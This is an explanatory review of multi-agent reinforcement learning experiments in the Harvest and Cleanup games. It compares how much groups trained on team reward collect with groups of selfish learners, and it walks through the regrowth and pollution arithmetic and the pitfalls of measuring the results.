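# Team reward training in Harvest and Cleanup: how much more groups collect, under what conditions, and who gets it

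## What are Harvest and Cleanup, and what does team reward change?

Harvest and Cleanup are two small computer games that researchers use to study cooperation. In each game, several learning programs, called agents, collect apples on a shared grid. The supply of apples depends on how the whole group behaves, and an agent can collect more for itself, at least for a while, by acting in a way that shrinks the supply for everyone. When each agent learns only from the apples it collects itself, the group tends to end up with few apples or none. One simple remedy is to give every agent the whole group's reward to learn from. Researchers call this team, common or collective reward, and groups that learn from it usually collect far more.

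### The two games

Each agent controls one figure on the grid. At every time step it moves, turns or fires a beam. In both games, its only reward is 1 for each apple it collects. An agent sees only a window of cells around itself. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), where groups of five played both games, the window was 15 by 15 cells. In *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a faster rewrite of the games, it is 11 by 11. An agent in one corner may therefore be unable to tell that the apples on the far side of the map are gone.

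The beam lets agents punish each other. In the 2018 version, a hit subtracts 50 from the target's reward and 1 from the shooter's, and a miss subtracts nothing. Each hit therefore lowers the group's total by 51, cancelling the reward from 51 apples. In other versions, the beam removes the target from play for a while.

In Harvest, apples are the only resource agents have to maintain. An apple grows back only if other apples are nearby, and the more there are, the sooner it returns (the exact probabilities are given with the Harvest results). If agents pick every apple in a patch, it stays empty until the map resets at the end of the episode. A group that picks slowly can keep collecting apples for the whole episode.

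Cleanup splits the map into an orchard and a river. As waste builds up in the river, apples in the orchard grow more slowly, and above a certain level of waste they stop growing. Agents can clear waste with a second beam. Cleaning earns no reward, and the river is away from the orchard, so agents can't collect apples while they clean. Hughes and colleagues started each episode with enough waste in the river to stop apple growth, so a group in which no one cleans gets nothing. In SocialJax, the river stays clean for the first 50 steps and then begins to fill with waste.

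Economists would call the apples in Harvest a common-pool resource, because agents can't easily keep others away from them and any apple one agent takes is gone for the rest. They would call the clean river in Cleanup a public good, because everyone benefits from it but someone has to do the cleaning. Cooperation in Harvest therefore means holding back from taking apples, while in Cleanup it means that some agents leave to clean the river.

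### Two training signals

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. Its policy is a rule for choosing an action based on what it currently observes. In these studies, a neural network computes the policy, and the learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. In the basic set-up, each agent learns separately and treats the others as part of its surroundings, which keep changing because the others are learning too.

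Write $r_i^t$ for the reward that agent $i$ collects at step $t$. Under individual reward, agent $i$ learns to maximise

$$V_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r_i^t\right],$$

and under team reward every one of the $n$ agents learns to maximise

$$V_{\text{team}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j^t\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance events. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. Team reward changes whose apples count but not how they are discounted, so a group could in principle still eat too fast because its agents weigh the near future too heavily.

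Some papers give each agent the mean of all rewards instead of the sum. This doesn't change which policies are best, because the mean is just the sum divided by $n$. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme in which each agent keeps a fixed share of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. When each agent keeps $1/n$ of its reward, it receives exactly the group mean.

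There is a small trap here. The equivalence holds only when the agent receives nothing besides the team signal. If a designer adds the group's reward on top of the agent's own, sum and mean pull apart: with seven agents, "own plus sum" values another agent's apple at half of one's own, and "own plus mean" at an eighth. (The size of the numbers can also matter to a learning algorithm in practice, even where the best policy is the same.)

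In this literature, a "selfish" agent is one that learns from individual reward. An agent trained on team reward instead still sees only its own window of the grid and chooses only its own moves.

### Where the two signals disagree

Suppose an act gives an agent a private gain $b$ now but reduces the group's later rewards by a discounted total of $L$, spread evenly across all $n$ agents. The act changes the agent's own return by $b - L/n$ and the group's total return by $b - L$. A selfish agent therefore gains from the act whenever $L < nb$, while an agent on team reward gains only when $L < b$. When the loss is between $b$ and $nb$, the act benefits a selfish agent but harms the group.

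In Harvest the act is picking an apple from a thinning patch, $b$ is 1, and $L$ is the number of future apples that will now never grow. With seven agents:

| Future apples lost to the group ($L$) | Change for a selfish agent ($1 - L/7$) | Change for the group ($1 - L$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.93 | +0.5 |
| 3 | +0.57 | −2 |
| 6 | +0.14 | −5 |
| 8 | −0.14 | −7 |

A team learner stops picking when taking an apple would lose the group more than one later apple, while a selfish learner keeps picking until the loss passes seven, because it bears only a seventh of that loss. If all seven agents take an apple that loses the group three later ones, each gains 1 apple but bears a seventh of the 21 lost, which leaves it 2 apples worse off.

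This is an old idea in economics. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) brought Harvest into reinforcement learning in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where they state the idea as a prediction that agents keep taking as long as their share of the social cost is below what they gain. For a single agent the two limits coincide, since $L/1$ is $L$, and Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, following a route close to the best possible one.

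Willis and colleagues give some evidence on what happens in between. They trained selfish agents in Harvest while raising the group size from one to seven. With two to four agents, the apples kept growing back in all five training runs. With five to seven, the harvest collapsed, which they attribute to each agent's share of the loss becoming small enough to ignore. That fits the inequality, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because larger groups probably also put more harvesters on the same patches. The paper reports rescaling Cleanup's growth rates to the number of players but mentions no such change for Harvest.

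Cleanup reverses this trade-off. An agent gives up reward $c$ now, mostly from apples it could have eaten while it was at the river, and creates a benefit $B$ that all $n$ agents share evenly. Cleaning increases a selfish agent's reward when $B/n > c$ and the team's total reward when $B > c$. If there are seven agents and cleaning means giving up one apple, a selfish agent cleans only when its effort will grow more than seven apples, while a team learner cleans when it will grow more than one. Selfish agents therefore clean too little in Cleanup, just as they take too much in Harvest.

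The even split is a simplification, because an agent with a patch to itself bears nearly all of the loss when it overpicks. When Perolat and colleagues gave only one of twelve agents a working beam, that agent kept the others out of its territory and harvested sustainably inside it. Treating $L$ and $B$ as fixed numbers is also a simplification, because in the real games they depend on what the other agents are doing.

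### Social dilemmas and how to plot them

In a social dilemma, each party can gain by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. The textbook case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) gives example payoffs. Two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 4 while the cooperator gets 0. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. Team reward, in its simplest form, gives each player the sum of both payoffs. Each then gets 6 if both cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

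In Harvest or Cleanup no single button means "cooperate". An agent cooperates, or fails to, through hundreds of moves. Leibo and colleagues therefore attached the two words to whole policies and defined a sequential social dilemma as a game over many steps in which a cooperative and a defecting policy produce payoffs with the structure of a dilemma. Their definition covered two players. Hughes and colleagues extended it to $N$. Let $R_c(k)$ be the average return of the cooperators when $k$ agents cooperate, and $R_d(k)$ that of the defectors. The game is a sequential social dilemma if

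- everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting, $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$;
- a cooperator does better among cooperators than when defectors exploit it, which they write as $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$;
- at least one motive to defect exists, fear or greed.

Fear means that defecting brings an agent more reward than cooperating when few others cooperate, because the rest would exploit a lone contributor. Greed means that defecting brings more reward when many others cooperate, because there is plenty to live off. Both terms refer to positions on a graph, not to emotions.

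That graph is the Schelling diagram. Its horizontal axis counts how many of the *other* agents cooperate, and its two curves show what the remaining agent would earn by cooperating and by defecting. The game has fear if the defectors' curve is higher at the left-hand end, where none of the others cooperate, and greed if it is higher at the right-hand end, where all of them do. In a dilemma, the right-hand end of the cooperators' curve is also higher than the left-hand end of the defectors' curve, so the group earns more when everyone cooperates than when everyone defects.

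Drawing the curves requires policies for the agents, which the two groups of researchers obtained differently. Hughes and colleagues altered the games. In Harvest, they blocked some agents from picking apples where they were sparse, and in Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean and gave the others a small group reward. Guo and colleagues instead trained cooperators with team reward and defectors with individual reward, and averaged the results over 30 episodes.

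Guo and colleagues' diagrams show different incentives in the two games. In Harvest on an open map, they find fear, meaning that an agent does better by defecting when some of the others defect, but better by cooperating when all of them cooperate. In Cleanup, they find greed. Apples grow only if at least three cooperators clean, and once enough of them do, an agent that stays in the orchard earns more than one that cleans.

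The inequality helps explain this. In Harvest, the loss $L$ from killing a patch can be large enough that even one agent's share of it exceeds the value of an apple, so an agent does better by showing restraint as long as the others do too. Among selfish harvesters, if one agent leaves the last apple, another soon takes it and the patch dies anyway. The loss caused by one's own picking is then close to nothing, and $b$ is larger. In Cleanup, extra cleaning adds less once the river is clean enough, and what it adds goes mostly to others. The defectors in the Harvest diagrams had learned among other selfish agents and strip patches bare. A defector that had learned among cooperators to cheat more sparingly might do better, and we can't rule this out from a diagram made with only one kind of defector.

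Willis and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, in which the group's total must rise whenever any one agent switches from defecting to cooperating. In such a game, team reward removes both motives to defect, since every switch to cooperation raises the agent's own reward. A learning algorithm may still fail to find the cooperative policy, because a shared reward makes it harder to tell how much each agent's actions contributed, and an agent may do little while being rewarded for the others' work.

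### Measuring a group

The collective return is the total reward the game gives all agents in one episode, though some papers divide it by the number of agents or steps. Fines are subtracted from the reward for apples, so a group can eat many apples and still have a low return if its members keep shooting at each other.

Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards, calculated for each agent and then averaged across agents. In a 1,000-step episode, a steady harvest gives about 500, and a group that strips the map in the first hundred steps scores below 100. Because the measure reflects only timing, a group that ate a single apple at step 900 would score 900, so sustainability means little without the return. Neither figure shows how the agents divided the reward, which a separate equality score measures.

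### Where the games came from

This line of research began at DeepMind in 2017 with Gathering, one of two games Leibo and colleagues used to try out their definition. Two agents collected apples and could temporarily knock each other out of the game with a beam. According to DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, the agents learned to coexist when apples were plentiful and to fire more often as apples became scarce.

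Harvest followed in the same year, under the name "the commons game". Perolat and colleagues put twelve selfish learners on one map and tracked their collective return over training. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents were bad at picking apples, and the apples lasted. Then they became good at it, and the harvest crashed. At the low point, they collected less than half as much as at the start, when they were moving at random. The return later recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other. Each hit took a competitor out of play for 25 steps, and with fewer agents picking at any moment, the apples had time to regrow. Hughes and colleagues added Cleanup in 2018 and replaced the time-out with the fine. Both games later became part of Melting Pot, a collection of more than 50 multi-agent games that Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*.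 The SocialJax versions derive mainly from the Melting Pot versions.

The idea of paying agents for each other's success was in the air at the same time. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, studied the Stag Hunt, where two players each choose between a safe meal of mushrooms and a stag that they can catch only together. They gave an agent the utility $(1-\alpha)$ times its own reward plus $\alpha$ times its partner's; at $\alpha = 0.5$ this is team reward for two. Let a joint hunt pay 2 each and foraging 1, as in their experiments, and suppose that hunting alone costs 2. A selfish agent should then hunt only if it puts the chance that its partner will hunt above 3/4. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the threshold falls to 3/8, so many more starting points lead to the good outcome. They proved that the effect holds in general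 for two-player stag hunts, and that making even one of the two players care enough about its partner can suffice. It also showed up when neural networks learned more complicated two-player games. (One of these is called Harvest as well. It is a different game, on a 5-by-5 grid, about waiting for plants to ripen.)

Results were worse in larger groups. In a five-player game where the lowest individual effort determines everyone's payoff, coordination stayed poor even when all five agents were prosocial. Peysakhovich and Lerer also warned that in a true social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, and that rewards that depend on other agents' actions are noisier to learn from. A stag hunt is easier because joint hunting is stable once both players reach it. In Cleanup, full cooperation is not stable for selfish agents, because each can gain by defecting while the others cooperate.

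Hughes and colleagues were even more doubtful. They wrote that simply optimising the group's reward does not work, citing earlier research in which some agents became lazy under a shared reward, and they expected this problem to get worse with more agents. They also thought team reward was beside the point, because it assumes altruism and they wanted to explain how altruism arises. So they set team reward aside as a baseline and gave their agents an aversion to unequal rewards instead.

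## How much more do team-trained agents collect in Harvest, and is it restraint?

Later experiments in Harvest contradicted Hughes and colleagues' expectation that optimising the group's reward would fail. The clearest figures come from SocialJax, which Guo and colleagues released in 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026. On each of its three Harvest maps, groups trained on team reward collected about five to six times as much as groups of selfish learners.

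### The SocialJax experiments

Seven agents play each game of Harvest or Cleanup. They learn by independent PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that changes a policy only a little at each update, so that one unusual batch of games can't ruin the policy. "Independent" means that each agent learns from its own observations, without a central program that sees the whole map. In the main runs, all seven agents use one neural network (parameter sharing), so they differ only in what they observe. Guo and colleagues also trained seven separate networks and got almost the same learning curves.

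The comparison changes only the reward, from individual to team. The settings printed for Cleanup specify 300 million time steps, or 300,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each. SocialJax shortens such training by running its games on a graphics processor. A billion steps of its simplest game take less than three hours, compared with an estimated 150 hours or more with the older Melting Pot software.

The three Harvest maps differ in their walls. Open has no interior walls. Closed has two rooms of apple patches with one entrance each, so a single agent can guard a room by hitting intruders with the beam, which sends them elsewhere on the map. In Partnership, each room has two entrances, so guarding it takes two agents.

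| Map | Return, individual reward | Return, team reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 67 ± 0 | 420 ± 35 | 6.3 |
| Closed | 71 ± 1 | 338 ± 29 | 4.8 |
| Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 342 ± 17 | 5.0 |

The Open map figures, 67 apples for selfish agents and 420 for team-trained ones, are probably group totals, which works out to between nine and ten apples per selfish agent per episode and an average of 60 per team-trained agent. If each selfish agent had eaten 67 apples, the seven together would have eaten 469, more than the team-trained group's 420. But selfish groups leave about one apple standing on Open, and a group that strips a map early gets little beyond the apples that were there at the start. To eat 469, they would have needed a starting stock of several hundred, and even the most sparing agents in the study left only about 38 apples on that map.

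The ± figures are standard deviations. The selfish groups hardly vary, as expected if every run ends with the same bare map. The team-trained groups vary more, but on Open the gap of 353 apples is ten times the larger standard deviation. The printed settings launch one seed per run, so the standard deviations may come from a few runs, or from episodes within a run, and they are a poor guide to how often training fails altogether.

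### What a standing apple is worth

In SocialJax, the chance that an eaten apple grows back at each step depends on how many apples are within two cells of the empty spot. With three or more, the chance is 0.025 and the average wait is 40 steps. With two, the chance is 0.005 and the wait is 200 steps. With one, the chance is 0.001 and the wait is 1,000 steps, which is a whole episode. With none, the apple can't grow back.

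A small patch shows what follows from these numbers. Take five cells in the shape of a plus sign, where every cell is within range of every other. Suppose the agents always keep a certain number of apples standing and eat any further apple as soon as it grows. The expected harvest is the number of empty cells times the chance that each refills:

| Apples kept standing | Empty cells | Chance of regrowth per cell and step | Apples harvested per 1,000 steps |
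|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.001 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.025 | 50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.025 | 25 |
| 5 | 0 | – | 0 |

The harvest is largest when three apples are left. With fewer, growth slows because there are too few apples to seed the empty cells, and with more, it slows because there are too few empty cells for apples to grow in. Fisheries scientists call this peak the maximum sustainable yield.

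Suppose this patch is down to its last apple with 900 steps to go. An agent that eats it gets 1 apple, and the patch never regrows. If everyone leaves it, the first new apple appears after about 250 steps and the next about 67 steps later. From then on, the group can keep three apples standing and eat one every 20 steps, for a total of about 30 by the end of the episode.

Under team reward, eating the last apple gains an agent 1 and loses it about 30. Under individual reward, if the lost apples would have been split evenly among the seven agents, each agent's share of the loss is a little over 4, so even a selfish agent would do better to leave the apple, provided the other six leave it too. Under team reward, an agent receives the same reward whoever eats the apple, so it gains nothing by taking the apple before another agent does.

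This count treats an apple 400 steps away as equal to one now, which the learning algorithm doesn't do. With a discount factor of 0.99, the value in the printed Cleanup settings, a steady 0.05 apples per step is worth 0.05 × 99, or about 4.95 apples now. That is the value of the patch with three apples standing. With two standing, the wait for the third brings it down to 2.96, and with one standing, the longer wait brings it down to 0.84. The decisions then look like this, again with seven agents and an even split:

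| Apple the agent eats | Later apples lost (discounted) | Change for a selfish agent | Change for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third of three | 1.99 | +0.72 | −0.99 |
| Second of two | 2.12 | +0.70 | −1.12 |
| The last | 0.84 | +0.88 | +0.16 |

A selfish agent gains by eating at every stage. An agent on team reward should leave the apples alone when a patch has three or two left, but if only one is left, it does slightly better to eat it, because the patch would recover too late to count for much. In a larger patch, the agent should leave the last apple too. If that apple has twelve empty cells around it, the first new one appears after about 83 steps instead of 250.

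Guo and colleagues describe cooperation on the Open map as not collecting the last apple. By this arithmetic, a small patch needs protection two apples earlier, when three are left. The arithmetic also shows that restraint isn't always worthwhile under team reward, because how much restraint a group should learn depends on the discount factor and the size of the patches, as well as on whose apples count toward each agent's reward.

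### Did the agents leave apples standing?

Guo and colleagues measured both the return and the number of apples left on the map. On Open, the number of apples left rises from 0.91 under individual reward to 23.68 under team reward. It rises from 1.71 to 17.57 on Closed and from 1.42 to 17.75 on Partnership.

The returns alone support the same conclusion. An apple can regrow only near another apple, so a group can't get from 67 to 420 by picking faster. Most of the extra 353 apples must have grown during the episode, near apples that nobody had eaten yet. Regrowing about 400 apples in 1,000 steps requires an average of at least 16 empty cells, all refilling at the fastest rate.

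A high count isn't a goal in itself, though. Apples left unpicked when the episode ends earn no reward, so an ideal team that knew when the end was coming would pick every remaining apple in the last few steps. A group that never picked anything would have the highest count, as Guo and colleagues note.

Their experiments with social value orientation, or SVO, come part of the way towards that extreme. SVO gives each agent a target for how reward should be split between itself and the others. The current split is an angle,

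$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents. If they earn the same, the angle is 45 degrees, and if the agent earns nothing while the others earn something, it is 90. The agent then learns to maximise

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\right|,$$

its own reward minus a penalty, with weight $w$, for missing the target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$. A target of 90 degrees is called altruistic. Compared with agents on team reward, altruistic SVO agents left more apples on every map and collected fewer:

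| Map | Apples left, team reward | Apples left, altruistic SVO | Return, team reward | Return, altruistic SVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 23.68 | 37.67 | 420 | 255 |
| Closed | 17.57 | 22.70 | 338 | 310 |
| Partnership | 17.75 | 25.12 | 342 | 234 |

The altruistic groups still did far better than selfish ones. But on Open they left 14 more apples standing than the team-trained groups and collected 165 fewer. They left more standing than the number at which apples regrow fastest, so there were too few empty cells for new apples. About ten cells refilling at full speed would be enough to produce their return of 255.

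The formula suggests why this happens. An agent with a 90-degree target avoids the penalty by earning little *compared with the others*. When all seven agents have that target, each can reduce its penalty by holding back while another eats. The penalty doesn't depend on how much the group collects, since doubling everyone's reward would leave the angle unchanged. Team reward does depend on the group's total, and an apple that nobody eats adds nothing to it.

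The results at other angles fit this explanation. With a target of 45 degrees, which means equal earnings, groups on Open collected 68, no more than selfish learners, because seven agents that strip the map evenly hit the target exactly. At 67.5 degrees the return rose to 238. Some of the remaining gap between SVO and team reward could be because agents learn less well from the SVO penalty, which is a more complicated signal. But too much restraint is the more natural explanation, given the higher apple counts on all three maps.

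### Other ways to keep apples on the map

A high total in Harvest shows that apples survived long enough to seed new ones. Agents may have left apples they could have taken, but apples also survive when agents are bad at finding them, when fewer agents are looking, or when some agents drive the others away.

Perolat and colleagues had already seen incompetence protect the harvest, which crashed as soon as their agents became good at picking. A more recent example is *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), which trained Harvest agents to care about both the level and the fairness of future rewards. The return of ordinary independent learners rose quickly early in training, peaked and then fell to a much lower level. The new agents learned slowly but kept improving, and their final return was about the same as the ordinary learners' peak,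 so the two groups collected similar totals at their best.

That explanation is unlikely for SocialJax. Its selfish agents have the same network and training as the team-trained ones, and they can find apples, since they eat nearly all of them.

The possibility that a high total comes from an idle agent is harder to rule out. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five in Harvest with a bonus for affecting what other agents do. In some runs, one agent failed to learn and collected no apples. The group's total was then very high because, with one fewer harvester, the apples lasted longer. They called this a "spurious solution" and discarded every seed in which it occurred, a rule they credit to Hughes and colleagues.

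When one agent in a group is idle, the apples may last only because fewer agents are harvesting, and those agents may be picking as greedily as before. The group can still look restrained by every collective measure, because its total is high, apples remain on the map and the harvest runs steadily to the end. Similarly, Willis and colleagues found that a single harvester alone did best. Individual returns are needed to spot the idle agent, since a total of 420 could mean that seven agents ate 60 apples each, or that six ate 70 and one ate none.

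Jaques and colleagues tried a summary measure that takes this into account, multiplying the total by $1 - G$, where $G$ is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when all agents earn the same. The correction is mild. When one of $N$ agents gets nothing and the rest get equal amounts, $G$ is $1/N$. In a group of five, this lowers the score by a fifth, so the score still rises if leaving one agent idle increases the total by more than a quarter. With seven agents, the total only has to increase by more than a sixth. Reporting the lowest individual return is simpler and harder to game.

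This is less of a worry for the main SocialJax runs, where all seven agents share one network. In the experiments by Jaques and colleagues, each agent had its own network, so one could fail to learn while the other four succeeded. Agents that share a network follow the same policy, so one could stay idle for a whole episode only if that policy kept choosing inaction based on the agent's view of the map. The SocialJax runs with seven separate networks don't have that protection, although their similar totals are somewhat reassuring.

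Agents can also keep each other away from the apples. Hughes and colleagues gave some agents an aversion to earning less than others, and these agents learned to fine those who took too much. One such agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines, so the paper plots apples eaten separately from the return. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, by Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), groups of seven agents with this aversion that could see each other's rewards either almost stopped harvesting or began firing at one another, and ended with an average return of −1,935.

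In SocialJax, a hit from the beam removes an agent from its place, but the return includes no penalty for fighting over a patch. On the Closed and Partnership maps, some of the gain could come from agents that guard a room and harvest it slowly. The Open map is a better test of restraint because it has no doorways to guard, and team reward brought the largest gain there.

### What to check in a Harvest result

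The timing of the harvest shows whether a group lives off regrowth or off the starting stock. Mohamed and colleagues report this timing, as sustainability, alongside the return. Their agents can't see each other's rewards. Each agent learns to predict its own reward, uses that predictor to estimate how the others are doing from what it observes of them, and gives more weight to actions after which the others seem to do well. In Harvest with seven agents, the best version of this method doubled the return of plain PPO, and its agents ate their apples four times as late on average. Since no apple can be eaten after step 1,000, the average for plain PPO can't have been later than step 250.

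They also give a reason to see this as learned restraint. When an agent strips a patch, it estimates that the positions of the agents around it are worth less, so the learning algorithm gives less credit to stripping. The advantage over plain PPO remained when each agent saw only a 15-by-15 window. Agents with access to the others' true rewards collected even more, but almost all the extra apples went to one agent, which the total and the timing don't show.

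*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* measures timing differently, by plotting the group's reward over the course of one episode. The line is almost straight for the paper's own agents, which means they harvest steadily, while the baselines collect more slowly as the apples run out. The plot shows more than an average would, because a mean harvest time of 500 could come from a steady harvest or from a burst at the start and another at the end.

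*OpenSocialJax* (2026), which puts language models into open-ended versions of the two games, records the step at which the last apple is eaten. This measure detects a collapse, but it doesn't distinguish a well-managed orchard from one that nobody harvests. The paper also plots average return against the Gini coefficient, which partly solves this problem because an unharvested orchard gives a low return.

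Dropping seeds after seeing how their runs ended can change a comparison, particularly when there are few seeds. Jaques and colleagues used five per setting, so each one dropped removes a fifth of the evidence for that setting. A rule for dropping seeds is easier to trust if it applies to every training method and the paper reports how many seeds it removed from each. Mohamed and colleagues instead chose their settings on three seeds, froze them and trained again from scratch on eight new seeds, with no further selection.

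Team reward also makes it harder to justify excluding idle agents. A selfish agent that collects nothing gets no reward, so it is reasonable to say its training failed. But a team-trained agent gets the same reward as everyone else even when it collects nothing. If staying out of the orchard raises the total, the agent may have learned exactly what it was trained to do. When Jaques and colleagues trained agents to value the others' reward at 0.85 of their own, the totals rose in Harvest as expected, but the individual returns were extremely unequal. Discarding runs with idle agents would remove some of the outcomes that team reward tends to produce, while keeping them would count an agent's absence as restraint. If a paper reports results with and without these runs, along with each agent's return, readers can see how much of the gain depends on that choice.

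## How much more do they collect in Cleanup, and what makes it hard to learn?

In SocialJax's version of Cleanup, Guo and colleagues report that seven agents trained on individual reward collect nothing (a return of 0 ± 0), while seven trained on team reward get a return of 970 ± 90. If the team-trained agents shared the apples evenly, each would get about 139 per episode, or one every seven steps.

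The count of cleaned river tiles also rises, from 9.28 under individual reward to 109.54 under team reward. This is probably the number of tiles that are clean at a typical moment, not the number that agents clear during an episode. Waste can land on about 475 tiles in 1,000 steps, so a group that cleared only 110 of them would end the episode with far too much waste for apples to grow.

### What to compare 970 with

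The gains in Harvest could be given as ratios, but the gain in Cleanup cannot, because the baseline is zero. When a baseline is merely close to zero, small differences in it change the ratio greatly. Guo and colleagues trained agents with self-centred SVO targets of 0 and 22.5 degrees, and the groups returned 0.02 and 0.06, a difference of four apples in a hundred episodes. The team-trained return is 48,500 times the first figure but only about 16,000 times the second.

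The plain difference is more informative. Team-trained groups collect 970 more apples than selfish groups, almost eleven times the standard deviation. Selfish groups collect none, so practically all of the team-trained groups' apples result from cleaning. But the difference also depends on how many apples the orchard can grow, so we can't tell from it whether 970 is a good result.

On the same map, altruistic SVO agents returned 1,411, so the team-trained groups collected 69% of a total known to be possible. Agents that share only part of their reward collect even more than the SVO agents. Some of the gap to SVO may come from tuning, because Guo and colleagues tried several penalty weights for SVO and kept the best, while team reward has no such weight. But they also found that team reward beat altruistic SVO on all three Harvest maps, so something about Cleanup seems to make team reward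 harder to learn from.

### How waste stops the apples

Guo and colleagues describe the river as uncontaminated for the first 50 steps, which is hard to reconcile with a return of zero. Apples grow fastest when the river is clean, and selfish agents had no trouble finding apples in Harvest, so in Cleanup they should have collected at least a few before the waste built up.

The documentation page *Clean Up*, which covers a rewrite of the Melting Pot version for another software library, suggests a better reading. In that rewrite, the map already contains waste when the episode starts, and the 50 steps are a pause before new waste begins to arrive. SocialJax's version is also derived from Melting Pot's, so it probably works the same way.

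After the pause, one clean river tile becomes dirty with probability 0.5 at each step. That averages one tile every two steps, or 475 over the remaining 950 steps if there is always a clean tile left.

The share of the river that is dirty, $d$, then determines how fast apples grow. SocialJax gives the chance that an apple grows back as

$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{d - \theta_d}{\theta_r - \theta_d},\, 0\right),\, 1\right),$$

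where $\alpha$ is the maximum growth rate, $\theta_d$ the depletion threshold and $\theta_r$ the restoration threshold. Guo and colleagues label $\theta_d$ the lower end of the pollution range and $\theta_r$ the upper end. With those labels, apples would grow faster as the river got dirtier, which contradicts their own description of the game.

The defaults on the *Clean Up* page resolve this. They set $\alpha$ to 0.05, the depletion threshold to 0.4 and the restoration threshold to 0, so the depletion threshold is the *upper* end. The formula itself is then correct, and only the labels appear to be swapped. With these values it simplifies to

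$$P = 0.05\left(1 - \frac{d}{0.4}\right) \quad \text{for } d < 0.4,$$

and to zero once 40% or more of the river is dirty.

| Share of river that is dirty | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait for an apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 10% | 0.0375 | 27 steps |
| 20% | 0.025 | 40 steps |
| 30% | 0.0125 | 80 steps |
| 39% | 0.00125 | 800 steps |
| 40% or more | 0 | never |

In Cleanup, unlike in Harvest, the number of apples nearby doesn't affect how fast apples grow back. As long as the river is clean, they return at the same rate even after agents pick every one. Leaving apples unpicked therefore doesn't help the group, and its total depends on how well it keeps the river clean and how quickly it collects what grows.

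### Why a little cleaning earns nothing

Apples don't grow while pollution is above the threshold, so cleaning brings no reward until the group has done enough of it. Suppose a river has 100 tiles, 70 of them dirty at the start, and apples start to grow when fewer than 40 are dirty. Suppose also that an agent working at the river clears one tile every four steps, including time spent walking and turning.

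| Agents cleaning | Dirty tiles at step 50 | Average change per step after that | Do apples grow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | +0.5 | No |
| 1 | 57.5 | +0.25 | No |
| 2 | 45 | 0 | Only by luck |
| 3 | 32.5 | −0.25 | Yes, from about step 40 |

A lone cleaner clears a dozen tiles during the pause and then falls behind, because waste arrives twice as fast as the cleaner can remove it. Two cleaners keep up with new waste but remove enough of the old only when waste happens to arrive slowly for a while. Three cleaners clear the whole river by about step 180.

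These numbers are invented, but the pattern matches the minimum of three cleaners that Guo and colleagues found.

The benefit $B$ of cleaning in the earlier inequality depends on how many other agents are cleaning. When nobody else cleans, one agent's cleaning adds nothing to the group's harvest, so $B$ is zero even for an agent rewarded for every apple the group collects. When two others are already cleaning, a third agent's work takes the orchard from no apples to full.

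Under team reward, a group in which nobody cleans can be stuck, as in the stag hunt, because no agent can raise the total by changing its behaviour alone. An agent also loses nothing by cleaning ($c = 0$), since there are no apples to miss while it is at the river. An agent that cleans by itself therefore gets the same reward as one that stands still, so the learning algorithm has no difference in reward to learn from.

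### Finding out that cleaning works

Team reward removes the incentive to shirk, but that doesn't help until the group discovers that cleaning produces apples. Reinforcement learning programs discover this through exploration, in which the policy chooses actions partly at random and the algorithm reinforces whatever happens to work.

Agents acting at random are unlikely to clean this river. In the Melting Pot rewrite, one of each agent's nine actions fires the cleaning beam, so seven agents choosing at random would fire about 0.78 cleaning beams per step in total. If each successful shot clears one tile, nearly two-thirds of shots would have to succeed to keep up with new waste. Most would miss, because an agent has to be near the river and facing a dirty tile.

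Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) write in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* that when several agents are learning, useful exploration often requires a coordinated change in what they all do, which independent randomness in each agent's actions rarely produces. In Cleanup, this would require several agents to stay at the river for dozens of steps during the same episode.

SocialJax makes such luck more likely by running many games. In its printed settings, each update uses experience from 256 games run at once, and 300 million steps allow about 1,170 updates. If a few agents in one of those games happen to clean enough to grow some apples, the algorithm can reinforce that behaviour. Once the river's pollution is below the threshold, each further tile they clean raises the growth rate by the same amount, which also helps the group.

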